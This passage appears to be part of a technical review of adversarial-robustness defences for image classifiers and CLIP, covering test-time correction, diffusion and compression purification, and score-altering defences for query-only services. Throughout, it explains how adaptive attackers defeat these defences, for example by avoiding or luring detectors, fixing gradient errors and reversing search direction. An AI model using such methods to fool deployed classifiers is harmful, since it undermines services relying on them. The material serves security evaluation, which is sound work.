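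Adding strong noise, up to 48/255, to every image raised robust accuracy from 0.01% to 60.5%. The attacks in this test must have been fragile for plain noise to work this well. The difference in drift largely disappears in adversarially trained versions of CLIP, so the gate cannot protect them.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, use drift to decide how strongly to correct an image. They build on AOM, an earlier method that averages the embeddings of several noisy copies and moves the image's embedding towards this average or beyond it. AOM always uses the same amount of noise. ReACT-CLIP measures the drift under weak noise and under stronger noise, and computes the relative increase:

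r = (drift under stronger noise − drift under weak noise) / drift under weak noise

It then makes ten copies with a noise level of 0.03 + 0.042r. For example, if the drift rises from 0.2 to 0.5, r is 1.5 and the noise level is about 0.09. The embedding moves to a point twice as far away as the average of the copies. Whether the image is corrected depends on a separate score, which adds r to a measure of how much the predicted labels change under mild distortions.

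The next table shows average accuracy on 12 collections under ten-step PGD, computed on plain CLIP.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TTC | 62.6% | 32.4% | 23.3% | 9.7% | 5.5% |
| DOC | 62.9% | 43.7% | 32.4% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| MAC | 66.1% | 23.7% | 33.3% | 19.0% | 8.8% |
| AOM | 50.6% | 55.9% | 49.6% | 30.8% | 13.3% |
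| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% |

The most recent of these methods, *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has the defender plant a hidden trigger in the model, as an attacker would in a backdoor attack. The defender computes the average shift that attacks cause inside CLIP and edits one layer so that a shift in this direction produces a strong signal in another direction, which clean images hardly use. If the signal exceeds a threshold, the defence takes two counterattack steps away from the current embedding, then one that pulls the image's internal values back towards those typical of clean images.

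Average robust accuracy on 16 collections rose from 1.0% to 52.3% at a budget of 1/255, and clean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 61.1%. Processing a clean image takes 3.75 milliseconds instead of 3.37, while an image that triggers the repair takes about 57. The edit needs no training run, but it changes the weights, so Backdoor as Probe is not strictly a post-hoc defence.

Results for the same defence can differ widely between papers, even when the attack has the same name. At 4/255 under AutoAttack, the ReACT-CLIP paper reports an average of 23.6% for TTC, while Wang and colleagues report at most 0.6% in any of four groups of collections. Wang and colleagues used a different version of CLIP and only a targeted part of AutoAttack, with 50 steps. The 23.6% figure therefore can't be taken as TTC's worst case, even against an attacker who doesn't know about TTC.

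### When the attack gives away the answer

In the last row of the ReACT-CLIP table, accuracy is higher at 4/255 than at 1/255, which is suspicious because real worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 16/255 may also change it by only 1/255, and would do so if that worked better. The pattern is stronger under a 100-step attack on nine of the collections, where accuracy is 59.0% at 1/255 and 64.3% at 16/255.

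Malik, Aremu and colleagues explain that weak attacks are harder to tell from clean images, so the defence leaves some of them uncorrected. This explains the numbers well, but it also suggests that an attacker could avoid correction by making attacked images harder to tell from clean ones. The near-constant 60% shows that ReACT-CLIP copes with large perturbations that aren't designed to evade it, but not that a larger budget is useless to an attacker who knows about the defence.

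ATAC, Su and Balogh's own defence, produced an even stranger result on CIFAR-100, where the defended model classified 86.3% of attacked images correctly but only 52.7% of clean ones. ATAC makes five altered copies of an image, one flipped and four rotated, and compares their embeddings with the original's. For an attacked image, the differences tend to point the same way. If they agree closely enough, ATAC shifts the original embedding along their average direction.

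Su and Balogh's explanation is that the attack leaks the label. An untargeted attack pushes the embedding directly away from the correct caption, so a defence that can estimate the direction of the push can find its way back. They checked this on six collections by changing how much the attack depended on the true label:

| Attack on plain CLIP | ATAC's accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, budget 4/255 | 81.4% |
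| PGD, budget 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| PGD, stopped as soon as the label flips | 54.1% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong label | 35.4% |

The second row is not a meaningful measure of robustness, because a budget of 127.5/255 is enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no defence could classify. PGD didn't produce grey squares because it was maximising the loss of plain CLIP, and a strong push away from the right answer raises that loss more than grey does. The last two attackers also knew nothing about ATAC. They only pushed less hard or in a different direction, yet accuracy fell by 27 and 46 points.

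### Is an unaware attacker realistic?

Malik, Naseer and Khan call their threat model realistic because attackers rely on publicly available models and are "unaware of the deployed defense". *FPT-Noise* and the ReACT-CLIP paper make the same assumption. It has some merit, since an operator who runs CLIP on a private server doesn't have to disclose the defences around it. Anyone can compute perturbations on a public copy of CLIP and try them on many services at once, and a defence that stops these is worth having. Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that real attackers prefer the easiest method also suggests that few would bother to study a particular defence. A common protocol also makes methods easier to compare.

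But secrecy of this kind is hard to keep. The code for TTC and ReACT-CLIP is public, so it is available to attackers as well as operators. There are also few plausible defences for CLIP, so an attacker who doesn't know which one a service uses could attack several together, by maximising the average loss over plain CLIP and half a dozen published wrappers.

The attacker in these papers is also more limited than the word "unaware" suggests. This attacker computes one perturbation in advance, submits it and gives up. A real attacker would notice the failure and try something else. Even without knowing how a defence works, an attacker can still beat it by trial and error. RayS, for example, took 12.6 points off Anti-adversary's reported accuracy using only the labels that the defended system returned.

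Malik, Naseer and Khan add that the assumption is appropriate for their gate because the gate uses noise only to detect attacks, and the defences behind it work on the original image. This doesn't answer the objection, because an attacker can target a detector too. An attacker who knows how the gate works can aim for an image that drifts by less than 0.85. The gate sends such images straight to plain CLIP, which got 0.01% of attacked images right.

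The assumption is acceptable for a narrow claim, such as one that a wrapper stops perturbations copied from public CLIP. It can't support the claim that the wrapper makes CLIP robust, and it is least suitable where an attacker has a lot to gain from one success.

### What happened when attackers knew

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker might break TTC by maximising the loss on the counterattacked image instead of the original one. To get a usable gradient, the attacker would approximate the whole counterattack by a single step, similar to BPDA. Xing and colleagues give no results for this attack.

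Su and Balogh did test both TTC and ATAC against informed attackers, using two strategies for each. In the "lure" strategy against ATAC, the attacker triggers the correction and uses EOT to find a perturbation that still gives a wrong label afterwards. In the "avoid" strategy, the attacker tries to keep the correction from starting. In the lure strategy against TTC, the attacker looks for images whose embeddings the counterattack can hardly move, a slightly different goal from the one Xing and colleagues described.

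The table averages the separate results for the six collections in this test, at a budget of 4/255. The last row shows PMG-AFT, an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, whose results on the same collections come from Su and Balogh's main comparison.

| Defence | Clean | Unaware attacker | Informed, "avoid" | Informed, "lure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 54.7% | 16.5% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| ATAC | 57.3% | 79.7% | 24.6% | 7.7% |
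| PMG-AFT | 34.1% | does not apply | 7.6% (ordinary PGD) | 7.6% (ordinary PGD) |

ATAC seems to be ten times as good as fine-tuning with PMG-AFT when the attacker is unaware of the defence, but the two are level when the attacker is informed, with TTC well behind. ATAC still has the advantage of keeping clean accuracy far higher than PMG-AFT does. None of the three offers much protection at this attack budget.

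Su and Balogh point out that attacking ATAC takes longer than attacking TTC, at 0.65 seconds per image compared with 0.15. That difference is too small to discourage an attacker.

Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack on Backdoor as Probe. Their attacker maximises

loss of the edited model − β × (amount by which the probe's signal exceeds the threshold)

so the perturbation has to fool CLIP without setting off the detector. The number β sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. On ImageNet at a budget of 1/255, robust accuracy was 39.6% with β at 0 and fell to 27.2% with β at 0.1. At β = 1 it went back up to 34.7%, because the attacker gave up too much of the attack to avoid detection.

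The 27.2% is better than anything in the previous table, but the two tests are hard to compare because this budget is only a quarter as large. The attacker was also only partly informed, since the formula includes the detector but leaves out the repair step. Most of the defence's robustness comes from the repair. Without its two steps away from the current embedding, average robust accuracy across the 16 collections was 22.3% instead of 52.3%. An attacker who also took gradients through the repair, as the lure strategy did with ATAC's correction, might do considerably better. In Su and Balogh's tests, defeating the correction was more effective than avoiding it, for both defences.

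## Can an attacked input be cleaned before the model sees it?

Purification adds a cleaning step, g in h(f(g(x))), before the base model f. This step has to remove the attacker's change but leave enough of the picture for the model to recognise. It also has to work when the attacker computes gradients through both the purifier and the model. Most purifiers have done much worse against such attacks than their inventors reported.

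### Blurring, fewer colours and JPEG

A blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. Averaging over a square of 5 by 5 pixels shrinks changes of 8/255 with random signs to about a fifth of their size (1/√25). It preserves more of the picture itself, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

Reducing the colour depth means rounding each value to one of a few levels. With 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the scale from 0 to 255, a value of 120 becomes 119, and any change that keeps the value between 111 and 127 disappears. JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for the finest ones. This rounding may remove a faint, fine-grained perturbation.

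All three can stop an attacker who doesn't know about them, but an informed attacker can easily get round them. The attacker can get past the blur by changing whole patches of pixels in the same direction, because averaging barely weakens such a change. If the defence rounds pixel values, the attacker can push pixels just past a rounding boundary so that rounding enlarges the change, as in the earlier example of rounding to the nearest tenth. PGD finds such changes automatically once it has a usable gradient. A blur has an exact gradient, and BPDA supplies an approximate one for the rounding steps.

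According to *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), Guo et al. recommended JPEG compression as a very effective defence, but Shin and Song bypassed it entirely by making its rounding step differentiable. In that paper's ImageNet tests, an ordinary classifier behind JPEG kept 5.19% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 0.24% at 8/255.

### Compression that invents realistic detail

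In learned compression, one neural network turns an image into a short code and another rebuilds the image from it. Designers can train the pair only to match the original as closely as possible (low distortion), or also to make the result look like a natural photograph (realism). A compressor trained for realism may discard the exact texture of a tree's leaves and fill in a plausible one.

Räber and colleagues found that realism makes the defence considerably harder to attack. The table shows the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet. HiFiC is the realistic counterpart of Hyperprior, while CRDR and MRIC have an adjustable realism setting.

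| Compression | 4/255, less realistic | 4/255, realistic | 8/255, less realistic | 8/255, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.19% | – | 0.24% | – |
| ELIC | 16.43% | – | 4.98% | – |
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 0.98% | 11.83% | 0.02% | 6.65% |
| CRDR | 16.30% | 34.50% | 8.60% | 21.18% |
| MRIC | 26.68% | 39.00% | 12.20% | 21.10% |

Räber and colleagues tried several attacks on each compressor and kept the most effective one, except for MRIC, which they tested only with PGD. One attack took its gradients from a network trained to imitate the compressor. Another used the same compressor at a different realism setting, and a third tried to distort the rebuilt image as much as possible. They conclude that obfuscated gradients don't explain the result. They suggest that realistic images stay close to the classifier's training data, and that the invented detail hides the attack.

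The finding is interesting but modest. Unless stated otherwise, the attacks ran for only ten steps, and more steps might lower the figures. Even 39.00% is far below the 62.12% that the best adversarially trained ImageNet model in RobustBench achieves at the same budget. A defence that invents texture would also be a poor choice for images such as photographs of moles, where the texture may decide the diagnosis.

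### DiffPure: adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model can also fill in plausible detail, and an operator can choose how much of the original image it replaces. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which works in three steps:

1. Mix the input with random noise, up to a chosen level.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps with a pretrained diffusion model.
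3. Give the result to the base model.

The first step follows the formula

x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t\*)) · noise

Here x_a is the attacked image, and the noise is a separate random number for every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The noise level t\* runs from 0 to 1. As t\* rises, α falls from 1 to almost 0, so the image fades and noise replaces it.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t\* = 0.1, which gives an α of about 0.90 with the noise schedule in Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). The image keeps 95% of its contrast and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models normally use pixel values from −1 to 1, where a perturbation of 8/255 becomes about 0.06, so the noise is roughly five times as strong as the attack.

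Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but the two can still differ. In the earlier linear model with 784 pixels, noise of this strength typically moves the score by 0.45, while the attack still moves it by 2.33 because its small changes all push the score in the same direction. Noise alone would therefore rarely undo the attack on that image, and much depends on how the denoising step handles what remains of it.

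If the noise is too weak, the diffusion model restores the attack along with the picture, and if it is too strong, the noise destroys the picture's content as well as the attack. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph of a panda that loses first its bamboo stick and then its recognisable shape as the noise increases. The diffusion model can even return a clear picture of the wrong class. In Nie and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise level t\* rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best level was 0.075 for L-infinity attacks and 0.15 for StAdv, an attack that bends the image slightly. *DiffAttack* (2023) also found that a moderate level works best, but attributed the weakness of low levels to the short denoising process, which makes gradients easier to compute.

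In the original evaluation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, had 65.24% robust accuracy. In a separate test against StAdv, DiffPure reached 55.0%, while a network trained against L-infinity attacks reached 4.8%. Nie and colleagues presented this as a major advantage, since a purifier makes no assumptions about the form of the attack.

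### Better gradients, lower accuracy

To attack DiffPure with PGD, the attacker needs gradients through every denoising step, and storing all the steps takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which gets the gradient by solving a second equation numerically. This gradient is exact in theory, but Lee and Kim point out that its accuracy depends on how well the solver performs. They replaced the denoising process with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that the gradient computation fits in memory.

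Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% when the gradients came from the adjoint method and 46.84% when they came from a shorter version of the purification process. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD with the shorter process, leaving accuracy at 63.60%. Lee and Kim also tested three other purifiers, whose original evaluations had used BPDA as the strongest attack.

| Purifier | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, direct gradients |
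|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP, a score-based purifier | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO, which does not use diffusion | 47.18% | 0.00% |

The figure for ADP almost matches the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues had measured. Others have also confirmed the result for DiffPure. *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83% with full gradients, and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) measured 48.05% with an attack of only ten steps.

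Lee and Kim then proposed their own purifier, which runs the diffusion model eight times per image. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested it only against the attack that had beaten DiffPure, not against one designed for the new defence.

### One purification or ten?

All these estimates judge an attacked image by a single purification. But DiffPure draws new random numbers each time, so the same image may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) warned in *DiffHammer* that a single evaluation underestimates this risk. If an image fools the classifier after 20% of purifications, a single test will usually count it as harmless, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

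Kassis and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications led to a wrong label. They also corrected errors in earlier code for computing gradients. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 17.19% with the same budget of 8/255. Under the same rule, clean accuracy was 89.06%.

One proposed remedy is a majority vote, in which the system purifies ten copies of the input and returns the most common label. In the example above, the chance that six or more of the ten copies would be wrong is below 1%, so the vote would nearly always correct the mistake. Voting raised DiffPure's robust accuracy to 39.45% but took ten times as much computation. It can't help when the model misclassifies most of the purified copies, and ten copies are far too few for the mathematical guarantees that some other uses of diffusion denoisers provide.

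The relevant figure depends on the service. A login system can block a user after several failed attempts, while a spammer can send the same image as often as they like.

A newer purifier, MimicDiffusion, did even worse. It generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its reported robust accuracy of 92.67% fell to 25.78% with a majority vote of 128 copies, and to 2.73% when a single wrong copy counted as a failure. Kassis and colleagues attribute the inflated figure to the attack code, which ignored the guidance, the only way the input affects the result.

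One proposed explanation for why attacks with accurate gradients work so well is that the denoiser is also a neural network, so an attacker can fool it like any other. An attack computed through the whole system can make the denoiser produce an image that the classifier gets wrong, so the original perturbation doesn't have to survive the cleaning.

### An attack outside the norm budget

The best-known result in *DiffBreak* uses a different threat model, which limits LPIPS, a neural-network measure of how different two images look, but not how much any single pixel can change. Ordinary attacks change neighbouring pixels in different directions, and random noise hides such changes well. Kassis and colleagues instead gave each pixel its own adjustable smoothing filter, which spreads the changes over neighbouring pixels.

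Kassis and colleagues found that this attack left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with a majority vote. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did no better, at 0.78%.

These figures count against the broad claim that DiffPure can handle attacks of any form. Nie and colleagues supported that claim with StAdv. The attack here is smoother but of the same general kind, and neither has an L-infinity limit, so it is a fair test of the claim. The figures don't refute any claim about perturbations of up to 8/255, because the attack can exceed that budget.

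### How much of the protection comes from randomness?

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that DiffPure moves attacked images further from the clean originals instead of restoring them. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance grew from 1.08 to 3.64. This helps explain why BPDA works against JPEG compression but poorly against diffusion. BPDA approximates the defence with the identity function when computing gradients, and that approximation is poor when the defence changes the image so much.

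Most of the change in a purified image comes from the random numbers used to purify it. When Liu and Wei purified many slightly different versions of the same image, the random draw caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as the differences between the inputs did. An attack computed for one draw therefore does little against another. The perturbations for two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over many draws, but its perturbation still had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack on one particular draw.

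When they then fixed the random numbers, so that the attacker faced exactly the same process as in the final test, robust accuracy under PGD dropped from 71.9% to 23.7%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used a similar test and concluded that these purifiers evade attacks mainly through randomness. Liu and Wei give its result as 16.8%. In the original DiffPure paper, a variant with deterministic denoising had a robust accuracy of only 39.86%, which hints at the same reliance on randomness.

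The 23.7% accuracy shows how much protection remains without the randomness, and is well above the near-zero accuracy of an undefended network. It is not an estimate of accuracy in use, because even a fully informed attacker lacks the random numbers. With those numbers fixed, DiffPure shrank the differences between nearby images to about a quarter of their size. A random change of 8/255 would reach the classifier as about 2/255, though an attacker can look for changes that shrink less.

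A defence can legitimately use randomness that changes with every query. But the attacker doesn't need to guess the random values, because resubmitting the image gives another chance of a favourable draw. This explains the drop to 17.19% over ten purifications.

This makes it hard to judge newer purifiers that add more noise, such as NADD, which adds much more than DiffPure. To keep the content, NADD pulls the image during denoising towards a point at a set distance from the input, close enough to preserve the object but far enough not to restore the attack. It reached 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. It takes 1.08 seconds per image on one high-end processor, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's purifier.

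Nguyen and colleagues suspect that extra noise helps by misleading white-box attacks, a protection that repeated attempts can weaken. Nie and colleagues originally reported 44.39% accuracy under attack for DiffPure with one ImageNet classifier. Kassis and colleagues later measured 29.69% for the same combination with a majority vote of eight, and 12.11% when any error counted as a failure.

### One perturbation against many purifiers

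An operator might keep the choice of purifier secret or switch between several at random. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this would help. They used PGD with EOT to attack an ImageNet classifier through a diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tried the resulting images on the same classifier behind eight other purifiers, including a blur, JPEG, DiffPure and MimicDiffusion.

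At a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, without querying the target systems. The attacker had the classifier's weights, so the result applies best to an operator who puts a secret purifier in front of a public model.

Their explanation is that different purifiers leave similar parts of the image open to attack. Strong purifiers suppress changes in more places, so a change that survives a strong purifier is likely to survive a weak one too. But attacks computed on weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong diffusion purifiers. Switching randomly between purifiers therefore adds little protection if an attacker can compute the perturbation on one of the stronger ones.

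### TARO: purification by optimisation

Another approach is to search for a clean image step by step. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, start from the attacked image and repeat the following:

1. Add a little noise to one copy of the current image and more noise to another.
2. Denoise both with a pretrained diffusion model. This gives a fine version, which keeps more detail but may keep some of the attack, and a coarse version, which is smoother but safer.
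3. Compute a target, coarse + γ × (fine − coarse).
4. Move the current image towards the target.

The number γ sets how much detail to put back. If a pixel is 0.40 in the coarse version and 0.50 in the fine one, γ = 0.5 gives a target of 0.45, while γ = 1.5 gives 0.55, which goes beyond the fine version.

The basic version needs no training beyond that of the diffusion model. Its main idea, combining two noise levels, seems to contribute little against L-infinity attacks. With γ = 1, the coarse version drops out of the formula, leaving the fine version as the target. This setting scored 85.93% under PGD, compared with 87.04% for γ = 1.5, a difference smaller than the variation between trials. Most of the measured robustness must come from the repeated optimisation or from weaknesses in the attack.

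Wesego and Rooshenas also combined TARO with AAOpt, their earlier purifier. AAOpt uses a second network, trained on adversarial examples, to estimate whether the difference between the attacked image and the cleaned one looks like an attack. The combined method therefore requires training, and it may depend on the kinds of attack the second network was trained on.

The table compares two attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both using EOT. The first is PGD with a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purifier. The second is AutoAttack with gradients through the full purification process, run on 128 images. Score-Opt-O is an older purifier that also works by optimisation.

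| Purifier | PGD, approximated gradients | AutoAttack, full process |
|---|---|---|
| Score-Opt-O | 64.96% | 74.22% |
| AAOpt | 85.12% | 85.54% |
| TARO, two noise levels | 88.27% | 71.09% |
| TARO with AAOpt | 86.91% | 87.50% |

TARO's 17-point drop shows that the approximated gradients had hidden some of its weakness, but it doesn't measure their effect alone because the attack also changed. Score-Opt-O did better under the supposedly stricter test, which fits Lee and Kim's finding that AutoAttack can be weaker than PGD against random purifiers. They recommend PGD with direct gradients through the full process, a combination that neither column uses. The 71.09% is based on 91 correct answers out of 128, so it is uncertain by about eight points either way.

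Wesego and Rooshenas also ran the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*. In tests on samples of only 64 images, it reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0% but left TARO with AAOpt at 90.10%, close to its clean accuracy of about 92.6%. This may reflect real robustness, but an attack with faulty gradients would produce the same result.

### How CLIPure fell from 91.1% to zero

Faulty gradients are most dangerous for purifiers that optimise, as Wesego and Rooshenas showed when they re-tested CLIPure. This defence adjusts each input to improve a score computed with CLIP or a diffusion model. The reported robust accuracies of its two versions on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack were 91.1% and 88.0%, but both fell to 0.0% with corrected gradients.

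The error came from a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. This kind of purifier follows a slope at every step, and the slope depends on the input. An attacker has to know how the slope changes with the input, which takes a second derivative. PyTorch discards the information needed for this unless the programmer asks for it. Without it, the attack treats each slope as a constant.

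Suppose, for example, that the purifier replaces a pixel x with x minus 0.1 times the slope, and the slope rises by 30 for each unit of x. If the attacker raises x by 0.01, the slope rises by 0.3 and the purifier subtracts an extra 0.03, so the cleaned pixel falls by 0.02. An attack that treats the slope as fixed calculates that the cleaned pixel will rise by 0.01, so it pushes x the wrong way. EOT doesn't help, because it only averages many copies of the same wrong gradient.

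The CLIPure result shows that a defence can score above 90% in a standard white-box test and offer no measurable protection, though Wesego and Rooshenas stress that it doesn't prove purification by optimisation is useless. The faults in DiffPure's and MimicDiffusion's gradients were different from CLIPure's and from each other, but all three made the defences look stronger. Such errors are easy to miss because an attack that fails through a faulty gradient looks the same as one the defence stopped.

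TARO's figures need outside confirmation before an operator relies on them. The combined version's 87.50% would beat the best adversarially trained network in RobustBench by about 12 points without any change to the classifier, and would be close to the 90% at which Bartoldson and colleagues expect adversarial training to level off. A PGD attack through the full process, with several purifications of each image, would support such a claim much better than a test of 128 images under AutoAttack.

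## Can a service stop attackers who can only send queries?

Many operators keep their model on a server, where customers send an input and receive a label, usually with a confidence score for every label. This hides the model's weights if they aren't public, but attackers can still search by trial and error for inputs that fool the model, as in the Square Attack. The service can alter the scores to mislead the search, or check incoming queries for signs of one. Both approaches slow attacks down, but attackers who adapt to the defence have beaten most published versions.

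### What a confidence score gives away

Suppose a model gives an image the logits 2, 1 and 0 for three labels. Softmax turns them into confidence scores of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the gap between the top two is 0.42. The attacker tries small changes to the image, keeping one that narrows the gap to 0.41 and discarding one that widens it to 0.43. Neither change alters the label, so only the scores guide the search.

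Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, measured how quickly such a search works. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the Square Attack cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.78% to 39.38% within 100 queries per image, and to 0.09% within 2,500.

Defences that alter the scores often work on the logit margin, which is the highest logit minus the second highest. In the example, the margin is 1. An attacker who sees only confidence scores can calculate it, because it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the top score to the second.

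### AAA: reversing the slope

Chen and colleagues' defence, called AAA after the paper's title, divides the possible margins into intervals, 6 units long by default. Within each interval, the linear version makes the reported margin fall as the true margin rises, so a true margin L between 0 and 6 is reported as 6 − L. If a change to the image lowers the true margin from 5 to 4, the label stays the same but the reported margin rises from 1 to 2, and the attacker discards a change that was working.

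The service finds suitable logits with a short optimisation, which also moves the top score towards a better-calibrated value. In a well-calibrated model, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. AAA reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 3.52% to 2.46%. It increased the time per image only from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds.

After 2,500 queries of the Square Attack, the network with AAA had 80.59% accuracy, compared with 67.44% for an adversarially trained network. On clean inputs, the network with AAA kept its original accuracy of about 95%, while the adversarially trained network had 87%.

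An attacker can counter the linear version by searching in the opposite direction. When Chen and colleagues tried this, accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They therefore designed a sine version, in which the reported margin swings smoothly above and below the true one. Under the same reversed attack, its accuracy was 76.41%. They also argued that a real attacker would not know which defence a service uses and would have to use queries to find out.

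Two papers from 2026 separately found a way round the sine version that requires little knowledge of it. In the Pendulum attack by Dashtbani and colleagues, the attacker lowers the reported margin until k attempts in a row have failed, then raises it until another k have failed, and repeats. Raising the margin can take the attack over the next crest of the wave, whereas an ordinary attack gets stuck in a dip. On a CIFAR-10 network, with k = 10, this raised the Square Attack's success rate from 45.80% to 81.42% and the average number of queries per successful attack from 115 to 2,946.

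Fu and colleagues used the same idea, switching direction after 23 failures. This lowered an ImageNet network's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% with the sine version of AAA and from 79.9% to 17.5% with the linear version. An attacker can try this without identifying AAA, since being stuck is reason enough to change direction.

### Random noise and random scaling

Other defences make the scores unreliable by adding random noise. The random noise defence adds it to the input, and the boundary defence adds it to the logits. Both can change the predicted label. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to logits of 2 and 1 makes the second larger than the first about 24% of the time. Most images have larger margins, so overall accuracy falls by much less. On ImageNet, Dashtbani and colleagues measured a drop of 2.1 percentage points for the stronger of two levels of input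 noise and 2.2 points for the boundary defence.

Their own defence, Random Logit Scaling (RLS), multiplies all the logits by a single positive number m, chosen at random for each query. This preserves the order of the labels but changes the gaps between their scores, as the example shows.

| Scale m | Logits | Confidence scores | Gap between top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 50.6%, 30.7%, 18.6% | 0.20 |
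| 1 (no change) | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 6, 3, 0 | 95.0%, 4.7%, 0.2% | 0.90 |

If the service draws 0.5 for one query and 3 for the next, the gap appears to widen from 0.20 to about 0.90 even if the attacker's change slightly reduced the true margin.

The attacker's obvious response is to send the same image many times and average the answers, which is expectation over transformation (EOT) applied to queries. The next table gives results for a CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 12.75/255. The averaging attack and the ordinary attack used different samples of images.

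| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Square Attack success | Success when averaging 100 answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | – | 2.68% |
| Input noise, stronger level | 3.44 points | 79.02% | 84.92% | 4.54% |
| Boundary defence | 0.44 points | 66.19% | 84.36% | 2.63% |
| AAA, sine version | about 0 | 45.80% | does not apply | 2.20% |
| RLS, m from 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 59.85% | 74.07% | 4.01% |
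| RLS, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 43.05% | 73.24% | 4.48% |

RLS does better than noise against both attacks and never changes a label. But an attacker who uses averaging still defeats it for nearly three quarters of the images, with just over 2,000 queries per success.

Averaging removes the random scale slowly. For m between 0.5 and 10, the mean is 5.25 and the standard deviation is 2.74. The average of 100 logit margins therefore has a typical error of about 5%, enough to hide the effect of a small change to the image.

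With the widest range, the network's calibration error under RLS is 4.48%, almost the same as the 4.47% of images it gets wrong. This suggests that the service reports almost 100% confidence nearly every time, which is what multiplying logits by several hundred would do. Customers would then learn little more than the label. The calibration error is small only because the network is so accurate. A network that was right 75% of the time and always reported 100% confidence would have a calibration error of 25%.

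### Dashed Line Defense: breaking the curve

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense (DLD) to withstand attackers who change direction. It uses intervals of 6 like AAA, but the reported margin jumps between two branches. In the lowest interval, with the default settings, a true margin L becomes

- 1.8 + 0.7L on the upper branch, or
- 1.8 − 0.3L on the lower branch.

The branch depends on which narrow strip L falls in, and the strips alternate every 0.12 units. The service therefore reports true margins of 3.18, 3.06 and 2.94 as 4.03, 0.88 and 3.86. An attacker who gets from 3.18 to 3.06 appears to have made a huge improvement. After that, every further improvement seems to make things worse, unless a single change flips the label. An attacker who tries to raise the reported margin gets stuck on the upper branch in the same way.

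Fu and colleagues proved a bound for a version that picks the branch at random. If no step changes the margin by ε or more, an ordinary attacker with unlimited queries succeeds with a probability of at most

p^⌊(6 − ε)/ε⌋

where p is the chance of the upper branch and the brackets mean rounding down. For p = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the exponent is 11 and the probability is about 1 in 2,000. The measured success rate on one ImageNet network was 29.8%, even with a limit of 2,500 queries. The proof also assumes that the original image has a margin of at least 6. Many of the attacks in the experiment must have broken one of these assumptions, so the formula says little about real performance.

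The experiments used four search tactics: the ordinary Square Attack, a version that reversed direction after repeated failures, a version that accepted worse changes half of the time, and simulated annealing, which accepted them with a probability that shrank over time. This table shows each network's lowest accuracy under any of the four, on images it originally classified correctly.

| ImageNet network | No defence | Input noise, stronger level | AAA, sine version | DLD |
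|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 53.1% | 36.8% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 53.8% | 41.5% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 73.0% | 56.3% | 81.4% |

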